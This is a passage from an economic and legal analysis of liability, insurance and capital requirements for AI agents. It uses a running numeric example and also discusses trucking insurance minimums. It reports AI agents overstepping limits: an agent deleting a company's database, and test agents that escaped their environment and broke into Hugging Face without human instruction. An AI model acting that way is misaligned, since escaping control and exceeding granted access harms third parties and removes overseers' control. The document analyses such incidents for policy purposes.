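Meeting the standard of care costs the developer $230,000. If it falls short, it is liable, so its cheapest option is the care it would choose under strict liability, and its cost is the same as in the table. If victims can collect the full $10 million, that cost is $330,000, so the developer complies and saves $100,000. It would still comply if victims could collect somewhat less than the full harm, because complying would still be cheaper.

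The cost of ignoring the standard falls as the pool shrinks, and it reaches $230,000 when the pool is about $3.7 million. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, write the general condition as

x* = x̃ + p(x̃) · A′

where x* is the legal standard, x̃ is the care a negligent firm would choose, and A′ is the smallest pool at which the firm complies. With a $4 million pool, ignoring the standard costs $239,000 and the developer complies. With a $3 million pool it costs $210,000 and the developer doesn't. Care drops suddenly at the threshold, from $230,000 to about $130,000, and the risk jumps from 1 percent to 2.7 percent.

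With a $5 million pool, the firm spends $230,000 on care under negligence but only $161,000 under strict liability. With a $2 million pool, it spends $69,000 under either rule. Shavell attributes the advantage of negligence to its stronger incentive, since meeting the negligence standard removes liability altogether, while care under strict liability only makes the firm less likely to pay.

This advantage depends on the court being able to verify the developer's care. Suppose the court sets the standard at $100,000 because that is all the spending it can verify. It may be able to count test runs, for example, but not judge how well the developer designed them. A developer with a $5 million pool would then spend exactly $100,000 and leave a risk of 3.7 percent. Under strict liability, it would spend $161,000.

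Causation can also remove negligence's advantage over strict liability, because a negligent defendant may escape liability by showing that due care would not have prevented the accident. In the example, a developer with a $5 million pool has a 2 percent risk of an accident if it ignores the standard and a 1 percent risk if it complies, so half of the accidents it has when careless would have happened anyway. If it pays only for the other half, ignoring the standard costs it $161,000 in care and $50,000 in expected damages, or $211,000 in all, so it no longer complies. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that in this model negligence then produces no more care than strict liability. It can even produce less if the firm also pays for care out of the assets that victims could collect. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, also finds more care under strict liability when precautions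 cost money.

When defendants may be insolvent, Stremitzer and Tabbach (2009) favor a different way to handle causation, in which the court multiplies the harm by the probability that negligence caused it and charges that amount after every accident. In the example, the careless developer has a 2 percent chance of an accident and would owe $5 million each time. Without a ceiling, its expected damages would be $100,000, the same as if it paid $10 million for half of the accidents. But a $5 million pool covers a $5 million award in full and only half of a $10 million one. Ignoring the standard now costs $261,000, so the developer complies again.

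Stremitzer and Tabbach also suggest that courts should rely on statistical evidence and refuse to hear arguments about what caused the particular accident. This rule could make sense for AI agents even though they can keep detailed logs. If careless developers could use those logs to prove that some accidents were unavoidable, they would expect to pay less in damages. That would further weaken their incentive to take care, which is already weak when victims can collect little.

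### Too many agents at too low a price

The ceiling also affects how many agents people use. Under strict liability with full payment, each agent in the example costs its developer $330,000 a year in care and damages, on top of ordinary running costs. The developer has to recover that from customers, so only those who value the agent at more than $330,000 a year above its running costs will buy it. *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, an earlier paper also by Shavell, explains that a party that pays for all the losses it causes has to consider them when deciding how much of an activity to engage in, as well as how carefully to do it.

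With a $2 million pool, the price has to cover only $169,000 for care and damages. A customer who values the agent at $250,000 will now buy it, even though its total cost is $569,000, because the price leaves out the $400,000 of expected harm that victims bear. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage, because the utility compares the plant's savings with only the $100 million it could lose.

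A low ceiling can also turn a worthwhile deployment into a net loss. Suppose a customer values the agent at $400,000. Under full liability, the developer takes proper care, the total cost is $330,000, and the deployment produces a gain of $70,000. With the $2 million pool, the customer still buys the agent, but the developer spends less on safety and the deployment produces a loss of $169,000.

A negligence rule only partly solves this problem. A developer that meets the standard spends $230,000 and pays no damages, so its price leaves out the remaining $100,000 of expected harm. Customers who value the agent at between $230,000 and $330,000 buy it even though its full cost exceeds its value to them. This happens even if the developer could pay every claim. If the pool is too small to make the developer comply, the price falls further, to the same level as under strict liability.

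Safety regulation has a similar gap, as Shavell notes, because a firm that follows the rules does not pay for the accidents that still occur. A law requiring every developer to hold $10 million would correct both care and price in the example, but it would shut out a developer that could easily afford $330,000 a year but does not have $10 million. In Shavell's example, a chemical plant has expected losses of around $100,000 and possible losses of several million. Requiring owners to hold at least $2 million in assets would exclude some who would gladly have paid the expected loss and might have taken fairly good care. Compulsory insurance could let such firms operate, if the insurer charged them for the risk they create.

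### When the money for care comes out of the pool

Shavell assumed that spending on care does not reduce what victims can collect. That is reasonable when care means paying attention, as it does for a driver, but a software company pays for safety work with money that victims might otherwise collect. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, studied a firm that pays for care and damages out of the same limited assets. He found that such a firm may take too little care or too much, and that more wealth does not always mean more care.

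A firm like this loses A − x in an accident, because it has already spent x. It therefore chooses care to minimize

x + p(x) · (A − x)

A dollar spent on care is a dollar that victims cannot collect later. If the chance of an accident is 5 percent, spending that dollar reduces the damages the firm expects to pay by five cents, so the dollar of care costs it only 95 cents. Victims subsidize the other five cents through lower expected compensation. Miceli and Segerson show that the firm stops adding care when −p′(x) · (A − x) = 1 − p(x), where x is spending on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident, A is the firm's assets before that spending, and the right-hand side is the reduced price of a dollar of care.

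In the running example, this makes very little difference. A firm with $2 million spends about $71,000 on care instead of $69,000, and the risk falls from 5 percent to 4.9 percent. The subsidy cannot exceed the chance of an accident, so it matters mainly for activities that are very likely to go wrong.

Spending on care also weakens the incentive to take care, because it leaves the firm with less to lose. For a firm with $5 million in assets, this effect outweighs the subsidy, and the firm spends about $1,200 less on care than it would if the money came from a separate budget. A firm can spend too much on care here only if its assets are between roughly $10.13 million and $10.23 million, and the excess is less than $1,000.

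Most of the AI designs would lose even this small subsidy. A developer normally pays for training, testing and monitoring out of its own revenue, so this spending doesn't change the size of the pool victims can collect from. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, call this a two-pocket model, because one pocket pays for care and another pays damages, and they put statutory caps on liability in the same category. The subsidy could survive in an A-corp whose AI managers buy safeguards with the A-corp's own money, but not in a Delaware AIC already at its minimum capital, because the member would have to replace whatever the AIC spent.

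In its discussion of the most advanced AI models, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites Beard's effect as counteracting the usual lack of care. The effect is real, but when the risk of an accident is a few percent, it gives little reason to expect a thinly funded firm to be careful.

Legal costs matter more for very small pools. Miceli and Segerson assume that a defendant pays its own lawyers before victims receive anything. Suppose an A-corp owns $100,000, its defense costs $60,000, and a lawsuit costs the victims $50,000. The victims could collect at most $40,000, less than they would spend on the lawsuit, so they don't sue and the A-corp's liability is zero in practice. A slightly richer firm may even spend money on care partly to bring its remaining assets below the level at which victims would sue. In a Delaware AIC, the member's reimbursable legal expenses could drain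 the pool in a similar way.

### Precautions that make accidents smaller

The example so far concerns precautions, such as testing, that make an accident less likely but don't change how much harm it does. Other precautions limit the harm when an accident happens. In the PocketOS case, storing the backups elsewhere would not have stopped the agent from deleting the database, but it would have made the deletion much less serious.

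Dari Mattiacci and de Geest analyze four cases. A precaution may reduce only the chance of an accident, as a pilot's attention does, only the size of the harm, or both, as driving more slowly does. In the fourth case, a firm can take a separate precaution for each, like a shipowner who can buy navigation equipment to avoid a wreck and lifeboats to save people if there is one.

A firm that cannot pay for an accident in full gains nothing from reducing the harm unless it brings the harm below the value of its assets. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest give the example of a firm with assets of 100 and a 10 percent chance of an accident. If the firm drops a precaution and the harm rises from 120 to 240, expected harm rises from 12 to 24, but the firm's expected liability stays at 10. When a precaution affects only the size of the harm, the firm therefore takes either the right amount or none.

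When the firm can choose both kinds of precaution, it may also substitute one for the other. Suppose the developer in the running example can buy a backup system for $100,000 a year that cuts the harm from an accident from $10 million to $2 million. The best policy is to buy the backup system and spend $69,000 on testing. Expected harm is then $100,000, and the total cost is $269,000, less than the $330,000 total cost of relying on testing alone.

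If the developer has a $3 million pool, it skips the backups, even though it could pay for a $2 million accident in full. Its expected cost would be $269,000 if it bought them. If it skips them, an accident can cost it no more than $3 million, and it does best by spending $110,000 on testing, for an expected cost of $210,000.

This developer spends about $41,000 more on testing than it ideally should, so its testing budget alone would make it look unusually careful, yet expected harm still rises from $100,000 to $333,000. Under strict liability, the developer would buy the backups only if the pool exceeded about $5.4 million. Under a negligence rule that required both precautions, a pool of just over $2 million would be enough to make it comply. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest find that negligence improves on strict liability in all four cases, although their model does not let defendants argue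 that an accident was unavoidable.

A single precaution, perhaps giving an agent access to fewer databases, can affect both the chance and the size of an accident. The result then lies between those for precautions that affect only the chance and those that affect only the size. If a firm has a separate budget for care, it takes the right amount of this kind of precaution when its pool is large enough, and too little when its pool is smaller.

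Raising damages has no effect when the harm already exceeds the pool, but it can help if accidents vary in size and some cause less harm than the pool. Suppose half of an agent's accidents cost $1 million and half cost $19 million, for an average of $10 million. With a $2 million pool, the developer pays an average of $1.5 million per accident and spends about $41,000 on care. If the court charged $10 million for every accident, the developer would lose the whole $2 million each time and would spend $69,000 on care.

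Dari Mattiacci and de Geest prefer this approach, which they call average compensation, to punitive damages. It can be just as effective, and the court does not need to know how much money the defendant has. But it makes the developer pay the same for a small accident as for a large one, so it would be a bad rule where it is important to limit the size of accidents, for example by keeping backups.

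### Asking for less care in order to get more

A developer with few assets may ignore a negligence standard because meeting it costs too much compared with what the developer could lose. Ganuza and Gomez (2003), in *Optimal Negligence Rule under Limited Liability*, conclude that courts should sometimes lower the standard. In their model, the best standard is either the efficient level of care or the highest level the firm is willing to meet, whichever is lower.

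With a $2 million pool, ignoring the standard costs the developer $169,000, so it will meet any standard that costs less than that. If the court asks for $230,000, the developer ignores the standard and spends $69,000 on care. If the court asks for slightly under $169,000, the developer complies and spends about $100,000 more on care. The risk then falls from 5 percent to about 1.8 percent, and the total cost falls from $569,000 to about $353,000, not far above the $330,000 under full liability. Even a $1 million pool, which produces no care under the ordinary standard, would be enough to make the developer meet a standard of nearly $100,000.

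Ganuza and Gomez's numerical example has the same mathematical form as the one here. In both, the ordinary standard works as long as the firm's assets exceed about 37 percent of the harm (the harm divided by e). Below that point, the softer standard does better.

Courts and legislatures often have to set one standard for many firms. If some developers have $2 million pools and the rest have $5 million pools, a standard of $230,000 gets full care from the richer firms and very little from the poorer ones, while a standard of $169,000 gets a moderate amount from everyone. With the numbers here, the lower standard has the lower total cost if more than about one developer in ten has the smaller pool. Ganuza and Gomez show that the best standard depends on how assets are distributed as well as on their average, and that a richer group of firms can need a lower standard than a poorer one.

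Owners could weaken this rule because they choose how much money to put into a company. If the standard of care depended on that amount, an owner who put in $1 million instead of $2 million would cut the required care from $169,000 to $100,000. Ganuza and Gomez concede in the original paper that their rule does not work when firms can manipulate their assets, for example through thinly funded subsidiaries. Owners of A-corps and AICs would have this choice from the start.

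*Soft Negligence Standards and the Strategic Choice of Firm Size* (Ganuza and Gomez, 2011) takes up the objection by letting firms choose their own level of assets. Softer negligence standards still outperform both the efficient standard and strict liability. Lower standards also give firms more reason to be large, probably because a firm that intends to meet the standard will owe no damages and so gains little by keeping its assets small.

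They also find that the standard of care should be higher where it is expensive for firms to reduce their assets and exposure to liability. This raises a difficulty for the proposals on AI agents, because the cheaper the law makes it to put an agent in a company with little money, the less care a court can usefully demand from the people behind it.

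## When an insurer's premiums make up for the limit, and when they do not

A developer with a $2 million pool has too little reason to prevent a $10 million accident. Insurance could correct this without anyone raising another $8 million. If careful developers pay lower premiums, each developer pays upfront for the risk of harm it could not afford to compensate.

### Three policies for the same agent

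In the running example, an accident costs $10 million. The annual chance of an accident is 10 percent if the developer takes no care, and each $69,000 or so spent on care halves that chance. Suppose the law now requires a $10 million policy for each agent, victims can collect only from the policy, and insurers charge exactly what they expect to pay in claims.

An insurer that can observe care charges a developer $1 million a year if it spends nothing on care, $500,000 if it spends $69,000, and $100,000 if it spends $230,000. The developer wants the lowest total of care and premium, which is the same total it would face under full liability. It therefore spends $230,000 on care, which brings its total to $330,000 a year and leaves a risk of 1 percent.

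An insurer that cannot observe care has to charge every developer the same premium. Nothing the developer does will lower its premium, and the policy covers any accident, so the developer spends nothing on care. The insurer expects this and charges $1 million. Victims still recover everything they lose, but the developer now pays $1 million a year for an agent it could have run safely for $330,000, and accidents are ten times as likely.

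A policy can also cover too little. If the law requires only $2 million of cover, a perfectly priced premium is $2 million multiplied by the chance of an accident, so the developer spends $69,000 on care, as it would with $2 million of its own money at stake. The insurer has no reason to require more care, because it pays $2 million whether the accident costs $2 million or $10 million. The policy does make it cheaper to enter the business, because the developer pays a premium of $100,000 a year instead of setting aside $2 million.

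A developer that stands to lose only $2 million would not voluntarily buy the $10 million policy, even at a fair price, because its expected cost would rise from $169,000 to $330,000. It would be paying to cover losses that would otherwise fall on victims. Insurance is optional for a Delaware AIC, so the owners of the most thinly funded AICs would have the least reason to buy any.

### Requiring assets or requiring insurance

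A financial responsibility requirement is a law that makes firms hold a minimum of assets, bonds or insurance before they may operate. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) compared a rule that accepts only assets with one that lets a party make up any shortfall with insurance.

In Shavell's model, people's wealth is fixed, so an asset requirement makes nobody more careful. It works by keeping out the poorest people, who would take the least care and who most often take part when the activity does more harm than good. But it also keeps out some people whose activity is worth its risks. The best minimum is always lower than the full harm, because someone who can pay for almost all of the harm behaves almost as well as someone who can pay for all of it. Excluding that person prevents very little harm and can prevent a worthwhile activity.

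An insurance requirement does better if insurers can observe care, because it makes the people who buy insurance more careful and excludes only those who cannot afford the premium. Even that may be too strict for individuals, because some of what they value, such as driving to see a film, brings in no money to pay a premium. Firms earn money from their activities and may be able to borrow against it, so Shavell concludes that firms that endanger strangers should be required to have full cover, provided insurers can observe their care. When the victims are a firm's own customers, he finds that such requirements tend to do more harm than good, because customers already take known dangers into account when deciding what to pay.

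The result can reverse when insurers cannot observe care. Insurance then weakens the incentive to take care in two ways. One is ordinary moral hazard, and the other affects firms that an accident would bankrupt with or without insurance. Such a firm would lose everything it has left in an accident, and paying the premium leaves it with less to lose.

Suppose a developer owns $2 million, no shield protects that money, and the law requires its insurance and remaining assets to add up to $10 million. If the insurer cannot observe how careful the developer is, it charges a premium of about $630,000. The developer then has only $1.37 million at stake, so it cuts its spending on care from $69,000 to about $31,000, and the chance of an accident rises from 5 percent to 7.3 percent. Victims recover in full, but the total cost of care and accidents is higher than without insurance.

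| What stands behind the agent | Spending on care | Chance of an accident | Premium | Expected harm left with victims | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million policy, risk-based premium | $230,000 | 1% | $100,000 | $0 | $330,000 |
| $2 million policy, risk-based premium | $69,000 | 5% | $100,000 | $400,000 | $569,000 |
| $2 million of assets, no insurance | $69,000 | 5% | None | $400,000 | $569,000 |
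| $2 million of assets, topped up to $10 million by an insurer that cannot observe care | $31,000 | 7.3% | $630,000 | $0 | $761,000 |
| $10 million policy, flat premium | $0 | 10% | $1 million | $0 | $1 million |

Shavell gives an example in which the asset requirement does better than any insurance requirement. An accident does harm of 100, and care costing 2.49 cuts its chance from 15 percent to 10 percent. Half the people own 50 and half own 20, and the activity is worth 13 to some people and 5 to others. If the law requires assets of 50, only the richer half may take part. Those who would gain only 5 stay out, and the rest take care because it saves them 2.50 in expected liability. A low insurance requirement admits poorer people, who take no care and cause expected harm of 15 for a gain of at most 13. A requirement high enough to deter them also forces the richer half to buy insurance,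 and after paying the premium they have too little left to lose for care to be worthwhile.

In the opposite example, care makes no difference, so the only question is who should take part. An accident causes harm of 100 and always has a 10 percent chance of happening, so expected harm is 10. The activity is worth 15 to some people and 5 to others. An asset requirement must be at least 50 to deter the people who gain 5, but it then also excludes people who would gain 15 and have assets below 50. Compulsory insurance for the full 100 costs each person 10, which deters the people who gain 5 and admits those who gain 15 if they can pay the premium.

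AI agents seem closer to the first example, because testing and safeguards can greatly change how often an agent does damage. If insurers cannot judge that work, legislators have a good case for requiring capital instead of insurance. Shavell adds that the minimum should be higher where firms can raise money, because more worthwhile firms can then meet it. Many AI start-ups can raise money, but they may also be able to move assets out of victims' reach.

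### When the deployer pays and the developer chooses

The discussion so far assumes that the same firm pays the premium and chooses the level of care. In practice, the deployer may buy the policy while the developer decides how thoroughly to test the model. The deployer's premium can then affect the developer only through sales of the model.

Suppose a deployer can choose between a careful developer's agent, with a 1 percent risk, and a careless developer's agent, with a 10 percent risk. If insurers price the two risks accurately, a $10 million policy costs $100,000 for the first agent and $1 million for the second. The deployer would pay up to $900,000 a year more for the safer agent, so the careful developer can recover the $230,000 it spent on care. If insurers charge the same for both, the deployer has no financial reason to prefer the safer agent, and the careful developer cannot recover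 the money.

Premiums that reflect only part of the difference in risk give a weaker incentive. If they reflect a fifth of the true difference, a developer gains as much from care as it would with $2 million of its own money at stake, and it spends $69,000 on care. The incentive also depends on deployers responding to premiums. A business that has built its software around one company's model may keep using it even if its premium rises, and many businesses would accept a higher premium for a model that does more work.

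In the PocketOS case, the deployer's insurer would have been at least two steps away from Anthropic, which trained the model. The insurer could fairly easily have asked PocketOS where it kept its backups and which login keys an agent could find, but it would have learned much less from PocketOS about how Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.6.

After paying a claim, an insurer can usually also take over its customer's right to sue whoever else was responsible, which can include the developer. But the insurer gets only the rights the customer had, and contracts like Anysphere's leave very little to recover. A law requiring insurance for agents would therefore give developers a stronger incentive to take care if they had to buy the policy themselves, or if they could not use contracts to block these claims.

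### Pricing an agent that has no accident record

Insurers often use experience rating, which means judging a customer by its past claims and raising the premium after an accident. This would take far too long for a single new agent. In the example, an agent has a 99 percent chance of getting through a year without an accident if its developer took care, and a 90 percent chance if the developer took none, so the insurer learns almost nothing from one clean year. The careless developer's agent would have to run for about 29 years to have a 95 percent chance of at least one accident. A hundred such agents could provide the same experience in under four months, but only if they failed independently, and copies of one model may not. The developer may also replace the model before the insurer has learned much about it.

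The threat of a higher premium can still influence the developer before any accident happens. If an accident would raise its later premiums by $2 million in total, that prospect has the same effect on care as a $2 million pool. The threat works only if the developer expects to keep buying insurance.

An insurer can set a deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays itself, without an accident record. With a flat premium and a $2 million deductible, the developer has $2 million at stake again and spends $69,000 on care. With a deductible of $1 million or less, it spends nothing. So in this example a deductible is no better than a pool of the same size, and a firm with few assets cannot pay a large deductible.

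An exclusion, which removes certain losses from the policy, affects rich and poor firms in opposite ways. If a developer can pay for the excluded losses itself, the exclusion puts its own money at risk and gives it more reason to prevent them. But if a liability shield limits victims to the agent's policy, an exclusion for unauthorized deletions would leave victims uncompensated and the developer with no financial reason to prevent the deletions. The same happens when an insurer refuses a claim because the policyholder broke the policy's safety conditions.

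That leaves inspection, which lets an insurer base premiums on the care a developer takes or refuse to cover firms that take too little. Inspection can help even if the insurer doesn't see everything. Suppose it can verify only $100,000 of a developer's testing and requires that much testing for cover. The chance of an accident falls to 3.7 percent and the total cost to $468,000, less than half the cost under the flat premium. In this example, an insurer that can verify more than $69,000 of care does better than a $2 million asset requirement.

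Precautions that limit the size of an accident are often easier to check than testing. A developer with a $3 million pool had no reason to buy the $100,000 backup system that cut the harm to $2 million, but an insurer liable for up to $10 million has reason to ask for it. Even if the insurer can check only the backups, it can charge $200,000 with them and $1 million without them. The developer then buys the backups and skips all testing, and the total cost is $300,000, less than the lowest total possible with testing alone. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites theoretical work with a similar conclusion, that asset requirements may be better where a firm mainly controls the chance of an accident, and insurance where it mainly controls the size.

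Insurers have priced dangerous new technologies before. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, argues that the lack of accident data for AI is a distraction, because every new risk starts without any. Testers can cheaply attack a live AI system to see how it fails (red-teaming), which nobody could do with a nuclear plant. Even so, Trout reports, nuclear insurers estimated at least as early as the 1970s that a serious incident would occur about once in 400 reactor-years. That turned out to be roughly right, while the latest government report at the time gave an estimate of once in 20,000.

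An insurer that knows an industry's average risk can set the right premium for the industry as a whole, but premiums give firms an incentive to take care only if the insurer can tell safer firms from riskier ones. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers only the nuclear industry, does this by employing nuclear engineers, inspecting each plant and adjusting its premium to the results. There are few nuclear plants, and they change slowly. An insurer of AI agents would have to assess many more products and reassess them after each major update, and red-teaming could still miss the unusual situations that lead to accidents.

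Cyber insurance is probably the closer comparison. According to Trout, cyber insurers used to rely mainly on long annual questionnaires that customers filled in themselves. They now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, and they have agreed to require certain protections, such as a second proof of identity at login. Car insurance offers some evidence that monitoring can change behavior. An American study cited in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* found that safer drivers tended to accept monitoring in exchange for a possible discount, and then became 30 percent safer still. Insurers could use an agent's logs in the same way, at least to monitor permissions and confirmations, but they would learn less from them about the quality of the work done before release.

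### When insurance reduces harm overall

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company asks when insurers' efforts more than make up for moral hazard. The company helps insurers price and sell AI cover, so it would benefit from the mandate the article recommends, although it did not fund the research.

The article's first condition is that firms were already taking too little care, since otherwise an insurer has nothing to correct. The standard explanation is that firms can't pay for all the harm they might cause, but Trout gives other reasons for AI developers. They are racing for market share, and each bears the full cost of safety research that also helps its rivals. One company's disaster could damage the whole industry's reputation, as Three Mile Island damaged nuclear power's, so each company would like the others to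 pay for preventing one. The company most willing to race ahead probably underestimates the danger most.

Trout expects insurance to help most with rare, severe accidents that hurt people other than a firm's customers, because customers put less pressure on firms to prevent such accidents. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Insurance against frequent small releases sometimes made firms less careful or helped only slightly, while insurance against severe ones, such as leaks from storage tanks, seems to have reduced harm. Fuel tank insurance, which a later section examines, is the best test of risk-based premiums so far.

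The second condition is that the insurer makes a real effort, which depends a good deal on the size of the policy. People in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. A single large policy can justify an engineer's visit, but the same total cover divided among thousands of small policies usually gets standard terms. Designs that give each agent its own small pool would therefore create the kind of policy that insurers have the least reason to price carefully.

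Trout also thinks insurers do better when they specialize, and best when they are mutuals, which the policyholders own. A mutual's members pay for one another's accidents, so they have reasons to share safety research and to object when one of them is careless. Captives, which are insurance subsidiaries that cover only their parent company, do worst because they are not independent enough to restrain it. Trout recommends a narrow mandate under which a few major developers would jointly insure against catastrophes, with no option to use a captive. The article warns against a broad requirement for cheap, shallow cover, and a law that demanded a modest policy for every agent could easily become one.

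Insurers can also cut their costs without preventing any harm. A liability insurer pays only when its customer is legally liable, so hiring lawyers can be a better investment than improving safety. Trout describes cyber insurance cases in which insurers supplied lawyers after a breach, and the lawyers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company because the findings might have proved negligence. As a result, the company was harder to sue but learned less about what had gone wrong.

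Clear strict liability leaves less room for this because the insurer pays however careful the firm looks on paper, so it suits insurance better than negligence does. This complicates the previous section's finding that negligence works better when defendants have few assets. Negligence has the advantage if courts can observe care and thinly funded firms operate without insurance. The case for strict liability is stronger if insurers can observe care and every firm must be fully insured, because premiums then reflect even the risk of accidents that reasonable care would not have prevented.

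The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are more pessimistic. Trout quotes their view that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in ways that encourage firms to reduce the risks. One reply is that even crude premiums would help. A premium based on a company's size and the number of agents it runs would rise with the company's activity, even if it didn't reflect the company's precautions, and would slow the riskiest expansion.

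Crude premiums correct one problem in the example, because the price of an agent now includes the harm it is likely to do. But they make the price too high. At a flat premium of $1 million, a customer who values an agent at $400,000 won't buy it, although a careful developer could have supplied it for $330,000. Trout also expects crude premiums to encourage the industry as a whole to show that its technology is safe, but that incentive is weak for any one company. If twenty equal firms each pay a premium based on their combined claims, a precaution that saves $1,000 in expected claims lowers the premium of the firm that paid for it by only $50.

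### The market in 2025 and 2026

Until recently, most business insurance didn't mention AI, and policyholders could argue that ordinary policies covered it. The law firm Fenwick calls this "silent AI" cover and says it is rapidly ending.

In January 2026 ISO, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American insurance market, released its first exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* reports that the main form excludes coverage for injuries, property damage and advertising claims caused by AI. Insurers can choose whether to use it. According to S&P Global, the large insurers AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American have also asked regulators to let them limit what they pay for AI claims. Some exclusions that insurers have proposed for professional and management liability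 would bar any claim arising from AI in any form. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November 2026 AI exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most businesses had not checked whether they were still covered.

Under an exclusion this broad, premiums give no incentive to take care, because even the most careful user of AI loses cover. Research by the broker Willis, cited in Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, found that between January 2025 and January 2026 professional liability insurers moved from not mentioning AI to either covering it explicitly or excluding it completely.

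Cyber insurers have mostly continued to cover AI-related losses. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that they were generally clarifying their wording instead of adding exclusions, though PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* mentions a Financial Times report that some insurers wanted to cap AI losses in cyber policies. Cyber insurance still fits agents poorly, because most policies are written for security failures, such as break-ins, and an agent can do great damage with access that its owner deliberately gave it. The policyholder's own lost business is also the largest part of a typical cyber claim, so this insurance does more for a company like PocketOS than for the rental businesses that depend on it.

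Specialist insurers are filling some of the gaps. Claims Journal names Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL as selling cover for problems such as false outputs, poor performance and infringement of intellectual property. Information about the limits on this kind of cover is hard to find, but an unsigned guide on the website Insure Your Agent says one provider raised its limit to $25 million per organization in January 2026. That would pay for the $10 million accident in the running example, but it is well below the size at which Trout's contacts say insurers look closely.

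Some specialists combine insurance with safety certificates. Trout thinks demand for both comes from business customers who struggle to judge unproven AI products and want an outsider's assurance. A developer that passes the audit can then win sales from one that does not, which could solve the problem that the deployer pays while the developer chooses how much care to take. This works only if the certificate measures something that affects accidents. Trout warns that such checks could become box-ticking, and an insurer with little money at risk would lose little if they did.

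Insurers' pricing of AI risk remains rudimentary. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* quotes an insurance specialist who says that even cyber insurance is young, after about twenty years in substantive form, and that insurers have less history to work with for AI. Snape (2026), in *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*, reports that the broker Lockton expects autonomous transactions to change how insurers assess and price risk, because human safeguards become less effective. The size of potential losses is another difficulty. According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, an executive at the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million. Some insurers, however, are discussing exclusions for events in which one model causes losses at many companies at once.

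In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part over several days without human instruction. Rosanes writes in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* that insurers had not designed standard cyber policies for such an event. In October the Financial Times reported that insurers were preparing for claims worth millions of dollars from agents that escape control. 金融界's summary of that report, *英媒称保险公司正准备应对因AI代理“失控”而引发的数百万美元索赔* (2026), describes growing concern that executives such as OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei could be held responsible for what their models do. Insurers might then have to pay under directors' and officers' policies, which cover company leaders against lawsuits over their management.

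Those policies cover the people who decide how much a developer spends on safety, so the developer itself would pay the premiums. Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company's stock-market filing disclosed that the cost of this cover was rising. But a higher premium encourages care only if a safer developer would have paid less, and an industry-wide increase would have the same effect as the flat premium.

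Developers may have to pay the largest claims themselves. Criddle and Harris (2025), in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits, because insurers would not cover the full amounts. As long as that money lasts, an uninsured developer has a strong reason to be careful, because it pays all the damages itself. With an agent behind a liability shield, the same shortage of cover would weaken the reason to be careful. Victims could collect only the capital the agent's owner had put in, and no insurer would be checking how well the developer had tested the agent.

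## Trucking: a fixed insurance minimum and carriers that close and reopen

In 1980 Congress raised the minimum liability insurance that American trucking companies must carry, partly so that insurers would check how safely those companies operated. Many trucking companies are small and own little beyond a truck, but they can cause crashes costing millions. The industry therefore provides more than four decades of evidence on compulsory insurance for such firms.

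### The $750,000 minimum

The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 removed most of the barriers to starting a trucking company. Congress expected many new companies with little money, and the Department of Transportation had too few staff to police them. A national commission had recommended setting the insurance minimum high enough that insurers would inspect trucking companies on site, and updating it regularly. Hymel, Lee and colleagues (2013) recount this history in *Financial Responsibility Requirements for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, a study by the department's Volpe Center. They found no analysis explaining why Congress chose the minimum amounts it did.

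A trucking company, or carrier, that hauls general freight between states for hire must have $750,000 of insurance cover per crash. Carriers of oil need $1 million, and carriers of the most dangerous materials need $5 million. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) enforces these minimums, which took full effect in 1985 and do not rise with inflation. FMCSA (2026) calculates that the general-freight minimum would have been about $2.2 million in 2024 if it had kept up with consumer prices, and about $3.7 million if it had kept up with medical prices.

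The main attempt to raise the minimum followed FMCSA's *Examining the Appropriateness of the Current Financial Responsibility and Security Requirements* (2014), a report to Congress that drew on the Volpe Center's work. According to the Department of Transportation's *News Digest DOT 37-14* (2014), FMCSA had concluded that the minimums were inadequate for some crashes and was starting to write a new rule. That November, FMCSA asked the public for evidence and received almost 2,200 comments. It dropped the effort in 2017 because it still did not know how much coverage carriers were buying above the minimum, how much additional coverage would cost, or how far claims exceeded policy limits.

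In February 2026 FMCSA again told Congress that the costs of some fatal and severe crashes exceed the insurance minimums, but it is not working on a new rule. It says it would need insurers' records of individual claims to judge what the minimums should be. Insurers treat much of that information as proprietary, and many lawsuits end in confidential settlements.

### Few crashes exceed the limit, but they do much of the harm

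Opponents of a higher minimum say that very few crashes cost more than the current one. OOIDA (2020), the association of truckers who own their trucks, points out that the average crash costs around $18,000, a figure from Hymel and colleagues. They estimate that general-freight trucks cause 20 to 59 crashes a year that cost more than the minimum, or roughly 0.1 percent of their crashes. A 2013 study by the American Trucking Associations, a larger trade group, found that 0.73 percent of claims at two big insurers exceeded $1 million.

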